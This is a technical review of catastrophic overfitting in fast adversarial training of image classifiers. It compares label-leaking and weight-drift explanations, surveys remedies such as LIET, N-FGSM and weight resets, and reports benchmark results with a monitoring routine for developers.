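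In an ablation on PathMNIST, varying the step sizes mattered much less than the curvature rule, despite the paper's emphasis on varied steps. Replacing the random steps with equal ones lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature rule lowered it to 17.23%. PGD-10 also looks like a weak test on this dataset, since SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack is about ten points lower.

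### The true label is still in the attack

Random-start FGSM, N-FGSM, SORA and GradAlign all use the true label to compute the attack's single gradient, and GradAlign also uses it in its penalty. Because the gradient step depends on the label, the final perturbation can still contain label information even though the initial noise is independent of the label.

The noise hides little in the earlier two-class example, where FGSM shifted the sum S by 300. A random start with a step of 1.25ε shifts S by about 258. N-FGSM shifts it by the full 300, and its noise adds a spread of only about 3.5. A classifier that reverses its answer beyond a threshold of 150 could exploit either attack as easily as plain FGSM.

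In a deep network, unlike in that linear example, the gradient depends on where the attack starts, so noise can make the pattern less predictable. This probably makes the label harder to exploit, but the random start still fails on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10, and N-FGSM fails on PathMNIST at a budget of 8. Once a network has collapsed, its predictions can follow whatever label the attack used.

Randomness therefore doesn't remove label leaking, and a network trained with any of these methods still needs the label-free test. Taking the label out of the attack is a separate choice. Pan and Yao describe only one of the more than twenty fast methods in their benchmark, LIET, as preventing collapse by removing label information during training.

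## Why robustness collapses during training and how to prevent it

After catastrophic overfitting, a network is often more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, the same symptom that led Kurakin and colleagues to identify label leaking. Several groups have argued that the collapse is a form of label leaking. There is good evidence that collapsed networks use the perturbation to predict the label, especially at large perturbation budgets, but much less evidence that this starts the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) explains most of the collapse without referring to labels.

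### Testing collapsed networks with random labels

An FGSM perturbation depends on the picture, the network's weights and the label given to the attack. He et al. call the part that comes from the picture data-information, and the part that comes from the weights and the label self-information. They argue that a network collapses when it learns to classify by self-information. To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 picture a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted that label. With ten classes, chance is 10%, and a normal network should score below that because the attack pushes away from the label it uses.

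After the collapse, this figure reached about 40% for a network trained at a budget of 8 and over 90% for one trained at 16. A random label is the true one a tenth of the time, and a collapsed network nearly always gets those images right. The share of *wrong* labels that the network followed is therefore about

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 33% at a budget of 8

(0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 89% at a budget of 16

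So a perturbation of size 16 almost determines the model's answer, while one of size 8 determines it only about a third of the time. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* reports a similar reversal, which it calls "label flipping", where the FGSM noise ends up counteracting the increase in loss it was meant to produce.

He and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that extracts the label. Each channel in a convolutional layer applies its own filter to the picture. In a collapsed ResNet-18, the researchers removed the one first-layer channel, out of 64, whose output varied most. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 75.9% to 76.3%. Removing the equivalent channel from a healthy network lowered its FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. The result was less clear in a wider network with 16 first-layer channels, where removing one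 also lowered the healthy version's accuracy by 16 to 20 points on every measure.

Removing the channel still left accuracy under PGD close to zero, so label reading had not been hiding a robust network. When He and colleagues continued training without the channel, robustness returned quickly but later collapsed again.

The timing also leaves some doubt about whether label reading caused the collapse or resulted from it. The random-label figure kept climbing after the collapse, which suggests that much of the label reading developed once robustness was lost.

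Leaking does help explain two other results. At a budget of 16, networks collapsed even when each FGSM step started from a seven-step PGD perturbation, so a better starting point isn't enough to prevent collapse. PGD training also collapsed when its steps were 12 levels or longer, however many steps it took. One such step covers most of the budget, which makes the attack resemble FGSM.

### Label patterns from a grey image

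He and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every picture. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, asked whether the label information in one picture's perturbation also works on other pictures. They took a plain grey image, computed an FGSM perturbation on it for each class, and added these patterns to other images. They used two measures:

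- P_abnormal is the share of cases in which the pattern makes the network assign a higher probability to the pattern's own class. FGSM is supposed to lower that probability. A pattern with no effect on average would score about 50%.
- P_dominate is the share of cases in which that class becomes the network's answer. Chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10.

The table gives both in percent for collapsed networks, averaged over five runs.

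| Image used to compute the pattern | P_abnormal, budget 8 | P_dominate, budget 8 | P_abnormal, budget 16 | P_dominate, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 53.5 | 10.5 | 81.8 | 44.5 |
| Average of the training images | 53.8 | 10.6 | 81.4 | 45.5 |
| Plain black | 49.9 | 10.1 | 42.2 | 20.3 |
| Random noise | 48.7 | 9.9 | 50.7 | 11.1 |
| One test photograph | 51.2 | 10.1 | 73.1 | 26.1 |

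At a budget of 16, a pattern computed on an image with no content often makes the network classify an unrelated photograph as the pattern's class. The effect varies a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 20 and 27 points for the grey image, and almost disappears at a budget of 8. He and colleagues' networks still followed a third of wrong labels at that smaller budget, so the label information there seems to depend on the image it was computed from. A code that works across images seems to need a larger budget.

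Both groups started the attack from the clean image and switched off weight decay to make the collapse easy to reproduce. The label reading could be weaker under more usual training settings.

### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare these patterns to backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training pictures so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. A related technique makes a dataset "unlearnable" by adding noise to every picture, so that the network learns the noise instead of the pictures. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak version of an unlearnable dataset, in which FGSM supplies the noise.

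To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled their class average. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, the penalty raised the final accuracy of random-start FGSM under PGD-10 from 0.00% to 33.99%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.80% to 73.34%. This suggests that class-wide patterns contribute to the collapse. But the published formula calculates the penalty from gradient signs, whose derivative is almost always zero, so as written it couldn't change the weights. The code presumably does something different, so it is hard to be sure what the experiment removed.

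Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits the theory less well. They compared the perturbations of different classes and found them clearly distinct in a network that had not collapsed but completely overlapping in one that had. If the collapse simply added label information to the perturbations, the classes should have moved further apart. They conclude that most of a collapsed network's perturbation is unrelated to the class, and that the trigger is a small part of it.

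The comparison led to two remedies. One is to fine-tune a collapsed network on clean images for one pass through the data, as developers do to remove backdoors, and then resume adversarial training. With random-start FGSM, fine-tuning all the weights stabilized all three runs, while fine-tuning only the early layers stabilized none. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return afterward.

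Their longer-lasting remedy penalises unusually large weights, which they found in collapsed networks but not in stable ones. For each weight w in a convolutional layer whose weights have an average magnitude of w̄, the penalty is roughly

exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight 5w̄ from the average, 1 at 10w̄ and 7.4 at 12w̄, so ordinary weights can move freely. None of three runs at a budget of 16 collapsed. An ordinary penalty on all large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers only partly prevented it. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), several of the same researchers instead adjust the training signal for each image according to the network's current prediction.

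### Causing a collapse with planted features

All of this evidence comes from networks that collapsed by themselves. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, instead caused collapses deliberately by changing the data. They added a coarse pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

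x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Every entry of v(y) is +1 or −1, so β is the strength of the pattern in pixel levels. Then they ran plain FGSM training at budgets of 4 and 6, where it doesn't normally collapse on CIFAR-10. The outcome depended on how β compared with the budget ε:

- With β much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns, and robust accuracy was about the same as on the original data.
- With β much larger than ε, the patterns were too strong for an attack to hide. The network could classify by them alone and was very robust.
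- With β close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the last case, the patterns are enough to classify clean images but not to resist attacks. To do both, a network has to combine the patterns with the real content of the picture. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with β = 8 and ε = 6 and tested them on images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns belonging to other classes. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the picture content throughout training. The FGSM-trained network did the same until about the eighth pass through the data, when its robustness collapsed and it began to rely on the patterns alone.

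They explain this through the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the pixels change. Combining two kinds of feature requires a more nonlinear network, so curvature rose during both FGSM and PGD training. PGD could follow the curving loss and keep penalising the network for its vulnerabilities, but FGSM couldn't. Once the loss curved enough, the FGSM perturbations became ineffective, so training no longer forced the network to keep using the harder features. The FGSM-trained network's final curvature was 100 times that of the PGD-trained network.

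A control experiment supports the argument that the combination matters. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from the pictures everything that overlapped mathematically with the planted patterns, so the network no longer had to separate the two. Curvature stayed low, and none of the tested settings of β and ε caused a collapse.

These experiments show that easily learned features linked to the label can cause a collapse. This differs from label leaking because the label information was in the data, not in the perturbation. The perturbations also seem to be evidence against leaking. They partly resembled the planted patterns before the collapse, but afterwards they became fine-grained noise that did not resemble the patterns, although the network now classified by those patterns alone.

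Ortiz-Jimenez et al. call this noise meaningless. He et al. disagree, because their random-label test recovers labels from such noise and the channels they identified respond mainly to fine detail. Running a random-label test on the networks with planted patterns would help settle the disagreement. At a budget of 8, removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same filtered images. At a budget of 16, FGSM training on filtered images still ended at 0.0%.

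### How LIET removes label information

Pan, Tang and colleagues designed their training method, LIET, to remove the label patterns that they had found with the grey image. It works as follows:

1. For each class c, compute an FGSM perturbation on the grey image with c as the label. Call this pattern P_c.
2. For each training image x with true label y, choose at random between x + P_y and x − P_y.
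3. Compute the FGSM perturbation δ at this shifted image, using the true label.
4. Add δ to the *original* image x, and update the weights on the result.

The loss in the last step has two parts:

L(x + δ, y) + λ · JS( p(· given x), p(· given x + δ) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in TRADES. It penalises the network for giving different probabilities to the clean and altered images, so becoming more confident when it detects a perturbation lowers the loss less. The weight λ is 100 or 200 at a budget of 8, depending on the dataset, and 20 at a budget of 16.

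The patterns take very little computation. On CIFAR-10, Pan, Tang and colleagues recompute the ten patterns every ten batches, which adds ten single-image gradients for every 1,280 training images. They also replace a random part of each pattern with noise so the network can't adapt to a fixed set of starting points.

The earlier two-class example shows why the shift can help. A clean image of class +1 had S of about 20, FGSM lowered it to −280, and the classifier had learned to reverse its answer whenever S was beyond 150 in either direction. LIET computes its gradient at S = −280 or S = 320, both in the reversed region. As long as the classifier's score still varies there, following the gradient raises S instead of lowering it. The finished image then has S = 320, and the classifier misclassifies it. LIET therefore penalises the reversal that plain FGSM training rewards.

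LIET also smooths the labels, by different amounts for different classes, so that training rewards extreme confidence less. But label smoothing may help for reasons unrelated to leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studied robust overfitting, a slow decline in robust accuracy on test images that also affects PGD training. It found that networks gradually stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and that softer labels taken from another network help preserve them.

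In the reported CIFAR-10 experiments, LIET kept its robustness at budgets of both 8 and 16. This gives the leaking account some support, but the method changes the starting point, the loss and the labels together, so its success doesn't show that leaking causes collapses.

### Weight drift

Most studies of the collapse record results once per pass through the data, which is too coarse to show how it happens. Pan, who also led the work on LIET, saved the weights of a plain FGSM run every 100 batches, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. He also saved a running average of the weights, updated after every batch:

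w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Across one interval of 100 batches, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD-10 direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the harmful changes. The averaged weights were still 44% to 46% accurate under PGD-10 throughout. In a repeat with finer measurements, the main fall took only 75 batches. The average changes too slowly to follow such a fall, since the weights from the latest 75 batches make up only

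1 − 0.9995⁷⁵ ≈ 3.7%

of it.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones,

w(α) = w̄ + α · (w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1,

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. On the paths to collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, mostly after α = 0.6. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level the whole way, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction to which the training loss is almost blind. The optimiser follows the slope of the loss, so where there is almost no slope, nothing pulls the weights back.

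The 7.5% change in training loss is larger than it sounds, because Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4. With ten classes, the smoothed loss can't go below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change is therefore between 13% and 20% of the distance from guessing to a perfect fit. The training loss does change along the path, but still much less than robustness does.

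The fine-grained measurements also showed a short warning period: the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the main drop in robustness. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median, and these tended to be images on which the correct class initially had only a narrow lead.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

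If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights drift, the developer can copy the average back. Pan's rule measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every pass through the data, and makes this reset when accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. It then waits at least three passes before another reset, and allows five resets in total.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 passes of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad pass of every collapse brought a fall of at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 caught the collapse in time, and the finished network was 50.61% accurate under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one pass later, when the average already contained too many collapsed weights, and the finished network was 7.94% accurate.

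Pan applied the rule to a stronger single-step method, which adds two penalties for differences between the network's scores on the clean and attacked images. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four did with them, and only one needed any. Pan points out that four successes are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a separate run, a reset at a fixed time shortly before the collapse, with no monitoring, worked nearly as well, which showed that the benefit came from copying the average back.

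The same rule fails for plain FGSM training. The average stays robust during the collapse itself, but the weights then keep drifting in a consistent direction until the average collapses too. Each reset therefore starts from a worse point than the last. Without a limit, the rule reset a plain FGSM run 68 times in 100 passes. With the limit, the network reached 38.34% under AutoAttack, no better than keeping the averaged weights and never resetting. The penalties in the stronger method seem to remove the consistent part of the drift, leaving mostly random movement that cancels out in the average.

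### Whether leaking and drift conflict

The two accounts mostly cover different questions. He and colleagues describe what a collapsed network responds to, and Pan describes how its weights reached that state and why training doesn't reverse the change. A network could drift away from robustness and then start to rely on leaked labels, or relying on leaked labels could cause the drift.

They disagree about whether the network gains anything from the collapse. If it collapses because it has learned to read labels, the training loss should fall. Pan found no such fall, but accuracy under the training attack did rise in Pan's runs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier seen it roughly double during a collapse. Resets fail in plain FGSM training, which also suggests that something pushes the weights in a particular direction. That push could come from the reward for reading labels or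 from the preference for easy features that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe.

Removing the true label from the attack isn't enough to prevent a collapse. Wang and Zhang's least-likely-class training without noise, for example, left the network with no robustness to iterative attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also reports a collapse with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the network's prediction changes, so the problem isn't specific to FGSM.

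The most useful missing experiment would be to run the random-label test on weights saved every 25 batches through a collapse. Leaking is probably part of the cause if the network starts to follow random labels during the 200 to 300 batches of warning, and a consequence if it starts only afterwards. The evidence so far slightly favours the view that the loss first becomes too curved for FGSM, and leaking then makes the collapse deeper and harder to reverse, especially at large budgets.

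### A monitoring routine

A developer can guard against collapse without knowing which account is right. The routine below follows Pan's settings where possible.

1. Set aside 1,000 training images. After every pass through the data, measure clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy on them.
2. Keep a running average of the weights and test it too. Recompute its batch-normalisation averages on a few thousand training images first, because Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance with outdated ones.
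3. With a new dataset, a new method or a budget above 8, also compare the FGSM and PGD-10 directions on one batch every 50 updates. If their cosine falls to about half its usual value, run the full PGD-10 test immediately.
4. Treat a fall of more than 8 points in PGD-10 accuracy as a collapse.
5. If the averaged weights are still robust and the training method keeps them so, reset to them. With plain FGSM, stop, keep the best earlier weights, and start again with a more stable method.
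6. Run AutoAttack on the final network.

Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 takes 10,000 gradient computations per pass, compared with 98,000 for FGSM training on the remaining 49,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the test adds about 10% to the computation. Comparing directions adds about another 10%. The sampling error with 1,000 images is about ±3 points, and a smaller test set would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. The 8-point rule comes from runs at a budget of 8, so a developer using another budget should first check how much accuracy varies in healthy training.

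Shorter attacks can make a collapsed network look more robust. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2 levels, rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the network. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, since three steps follow the misleading gradients near the image and stop before reaching the harmful changes. FGSM accuracy jumps on both training and held-out images, so a sudden rise in it is a warning sign. PGD perturbations on a collapsed network also tend to stop partway to the edge of the budget, while on a healthy network they usually reach it, according to *Fast is better than free*.

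Even PGD-10 can miss a collapse. One of Pan's runs kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images, and its attack directions still agreed, with a cosine of 0.854. On the test set, the network's accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and about 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the held-out images' distribution, but PGD-50 also takes five times as many steps as PGD-10, so masking is another possible explanation. The visible sign of the collapse was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 79% to 81% in the healthy runs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had a similar result on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with planted patterns. After the collapse, PGD found no harmful changes, but AutoAttack found some.

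## Comparing the variants on clean accuracy, robust accuracy and cost

A fair comparison of training methods needs the same network, data and training schedule, because a change in weight decay alone can move robust accuracy by several points. Public leaderboards mix networks of very different sizes, and many leading entries train on huge numbers of synthetic images, so it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the training method. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to provide a fair comparison.

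### The benchmark's protocol

Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in a single codebase. They use ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. They train every method for 100 passes through the data with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and label smoothing, and without any extra images. The perturbation budget is 8 levels, as Pan states in the later paper on weight drift.

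They hold back 1,000 training images (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet) and keep the version of the network that has the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. They then measure its accuracy on the test set under AutoAttack and several other attacks. Each figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds. This selection is a form of early stopping, so if a run collapses, the reported network may come from before the collapse.

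The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2 ± 1.0 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 1,996 |
| Random start | 77.7 ± 4.7 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 1,941 |
| LIET | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.4 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 7,027 |

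The harder datasets, with 100 and 200 classes, give a similar ranking for robustness but not for clean accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 39.5 | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 2,072 | 40.0 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 8,109 |
| Random start | 49.0 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 2,066 | 43.9 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 8,129 |
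| N-FGSM | 53.2 | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 2,063 | 47.5 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 8,163 |
| LIET | 50.5 | 26.6 ± 0.1 | 2,344 | 44.8 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 11,463 |
| PGD | 59.1 | 21.4 ± 0.2 | 6,724 | 51.4 | 17.0 ± 0.1 | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.6 | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 7,015 | 48.1 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 28,573 |

LIET, which shifts each image by a class pattern before computing the attack, comes within half a point of averaged PGD's robust accuracy on all three datasets, in 33% to 40% of the time. However, its clean accuracy is lower by 7.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM is even faster and has higher clean accuracy than LIET on both of the harder datasets.

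### Why averaged PGD is the right comparison

On CIFAR-10, LIET appears to be 5.7 points more robust than PGD trained without weight averaging, but it is 0.5 points less robust than PGD trained with it. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it, so the plain PGD row is evidently the exception. The 5.7-point gap therefore includes the benefit of averaging, which PGD could also have had.

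Averaging also adds little training time. It increased PGD's training time by 1% and raised its robust accuracy by 6.2 points, although clean accuracy fell by 3.0 points. A developer who wants robustness would have little reason to leave it out.

The averaged score is also more reproducible. Pan, Tang and colleagues had run many of the same methods in their 2025 experiments on LIET, with the same network and nearly the same schedule. Their averaged PGD network scored 50.3% under AutoAttack, close to the benchmark's 50.5%. Without averaging, their network scored 48.7%, compared with 44.3% in the benchmark.

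### What the other fast methods add

The benchmark also includes methods that look better than LIET or N-FGSM in one respect. GAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and NuAT applies a related penalty to a whole batch at once. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training, and FGSM-RS-CS combines the random start with a method for smoothing the training curve. The first three results columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

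| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 49.2 | 22.1 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 2,876 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 81.0 | 2,937 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 79.7 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 80.5 | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 79.4 | 5,612 |
| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 75.2 | 1,979 |

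A method's rank on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for how it will do on a harder dataset. GAT compares well with averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher and its robust accuracy only 1.3 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, its robust accuracy is 8.4 points lower. NuAT also compares much worse with averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, and it is more robust than N-FGSM on both CIFAR datasets. FGSM-PGI is slightly more robust, but storing its perturbations raises memory use on Tiny-ImageNet to 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for N-FGSM. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD.

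The number of passes through the network predicts these times only roughly. Pan, Tang and colleagues calculated that PGD needs 5.5 times as much arithmetic as N-FGSM, but it took 4.8 times as long on their hardware and only 3.6 times as long in the benchmark. They calculated that LIET needs less than 1% more arithmetic than N-FGSM, but it took 37% longer. They attribute such gaps to weight updates and to the intermediate results some methods keep in memory. The count also seems to leave out the extra pass LIET needs to compare its outputs on clean and attacked images.

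### Reading the spread between runs

Random start and N-FGSM take the same time, and their average robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by 4.7 points. The more important difference is in the spread across runs, which is 5.3 points for random start and 0.4 for N-FGSM. A large spread usually means that some runs collapsed and others didn't, in which case the average isn't close to the accuracy of any single run.

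*SORA* has a clear example. Random-start training on CIFAR-10 averaged 14.15% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 20.01 points over three runs. Robust accuracies of 42.45%, 0% and 0% would give exactly those two numbers:

(42.45 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 14.15

√[ (28.30² + 14.15² + 14.15²) / 3 ] = 20.01

With PreActResNet-18, training evidently worked in all three runs, which averaged 42.48% with a spread of 0.23 points. The same arithmetic suggests that it worked in two of three runs with an SENet, and it failed in every run with a wide ResNet. The dataset, budget and method were the same throughout, so the choice of network can determine whether random-start training works.

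A small spread is reassuring, but three good runs are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

The test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 50% also has a sampling error of about ±1 point. Comparing networks on the same images reduces the error in the difference, but the gaps among LIET, NuAT, FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 are still too small to base a decision on.

### Two results for plain FGSM

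In the 2025 LIET experiments, plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 had a final clean accuracy of 91.0% and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, with hardly any variation across three runs. In the benchmark, the figures were 69.2% and 37.3%. Among the other methods in the first table, only PGD without averaging differs noticeably between the two sets of experiments. For random start, N-FGSM, LIET and averaged PGD, the two robust accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other.

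The published settings don't explain the discrepancy, because they are nearly identical. The benchmark and the LIET experiments both used a ResNet-18, a perturbation budget of 8 levels, 100 passes over the training data, batches of 128, and the same optimiser, weight decay and rate of weight averaging. Both chose the network by its PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The benchmark applied a label-smoothing factor of 0.4 to every method, while the LIET experiments list a value of 0.6 that varies by class. This may not be a real difference, since some researchers report the weight kept on the correct class and others report the weight removed from it.

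Pan describes the benchmark's figure as "EMA-rescued", where EMA is the running average of the weights. On this account, the network collapsed during training, but the averaged weights stayed robust long enough to provide a usable version. Averaging doesn't always rescue a network, since the LIET experiments also used it without success.

The 0.0% network also shows a weakness in the selection rule. It had 38.7% accuracy under PGD-10, 28.9% under PGD-20 and 19.5% under PGD-50, so a test with only ten steps made it look moderately robust. For plain FGSM at this budget, 37% is a lucky outcome.

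### Results at a budget of 16

Pan, Tang and colleagues also trained and tested at larger budgets, where most fast methods stopped working. The table gives percentages for budgets of 16 levels on the CIFAR datasets and 12 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
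| Random start | 66.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| GradAlign | 46.9 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 36.8 | 8.7 |
| N-FGSM | 63.1 | 22.5 | 39.4 | 11.2 | 38.0 | 11.1 |
| LIET | 52.7 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 12.0 | 35.2 | 11.3 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 71.1 | 25.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 12.3 |

N-FGSM and LIET were the only fast methods that stayed reliably robust. GradAlign kept some robustness, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by 26 points between runs. FGSM-PGI and NuAT, which were among the best methods at a budget of 8, fell to 0.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 88.1% and 91.8%, compared with 71.1% for averaged PGD. Such high clean accuracy after training at a large budget suggests that a model may not be robust.

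LIET matched averaged PGD's robustness on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 18.4 points lower. Compared with N-FGSM, its robust accuracy was 2.7 points higher and its clean accuracy 10.4 points lower, which many developers would consider a poor trade-off.

With the larger WideResNet-28-10, however, LIET had 68.3% clean accuracy and 23.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 68.1% and 21.7% for N-FGSM. These are single runs, so the robustness gap is uncertain. But LIET's clean accuracy was 15.6 points higher than on the smaller network, so much of the clean accuracy it lost there seems to be due to limited capacity.

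### The weight-reset method

Pan's November 2026 method, which copies the averaged weights back when robustness drops, has the highest published AutoAttack scores among fast methods under the benchmark's protocol. The scores are 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. The method beats LIET by about half a point on each dataset, and averaged PGD by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 79.7% over four runs, 2.7 points below averaged PGD. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD.

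The reset contributed little to the scores on the harder datasets, because it never fired in the reported runs there. Those gains come from the training loss, which combines penalties similar to those of NuAT and FGSM-PGI. That loss needs careful tuning. With the NuAT-style penalty at its CIFAR-10 strength, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan found better strengths by trying several values and lists the results as AutoAttack accuracies, which may slightly favour the chosen settings. A developer would have to repeat that search for a new dataset, and the 1.05 hours doesn't include the time it takes.

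Chao Pan is an author of the benchmark, LIET and the weight-reset method. The benchmark's code is public, and there is no sign that Pan and Yao treated other methods unfairly. Still, developers usually know best how to get good results from their own method, so an outside replication would be valuable. *SORA* gives some support for the N-FGSM result. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, N-FGSM was 2.2 points less robust than ten-step PGD, compared with 2.7 points in the benchmark. Neither *SORA* nor Zhao and colleagues included LIET in their comparisons.

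### The cost in clean accuracy

An undefended ResNet-18 had 93.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *SORA*'s experiments. Compared with that baseline, averaged PGD in the LIET experiments lost about 11 points at a budget of 8 and 22 at 16. N-FGSM lost about 14 and 30, and LIET about 12 and 40. These losses are approximate because the training schedules differed, but they are much too large to be explained by that difference.

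Zhao and colleagues also report that clean accuracy falls as the budget grows, and their work on error amplification partly explains why. They sorted each training batch by the network's confidence in the correct class and divided it into 32 groups. Lowering the budget from 8 to 4 for only the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. The network already misclassified most of those images, and attacking them at full strength reinforced the mistake. In a separate experiment with four groups, raising the budget to 16 caused a collapse when applied to the least confident images but not when applied to the most confident.

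Their method, DDG, therefore varies the budget between 4 and 12 levels. In a batch of 128, about eight images with the lowest confidence get roughly 4 levels, about eight with the highest get roughly 12, and nearly all the others get 8. DDG also adjusts the target labels of misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 82.7% accuracy on clean images and 48.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 80.4% and 44.5% for N-FGSM in the same experiments.

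Matching budgets to images matters. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Materials of 'Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training'*, assigned the same mixture of budgets at random, all three runs collapsed. DDG's PGD results need some caution because its accuracy was 60.4% under PGD-10, 12 points higher than under AutoAttack, while the difference for N-FGSM was only 5 points. Zhao and colleagues trained all these networks at budgets centred on 8, so their experiments don't show how much clean accuracy DDG would preserve at 16.

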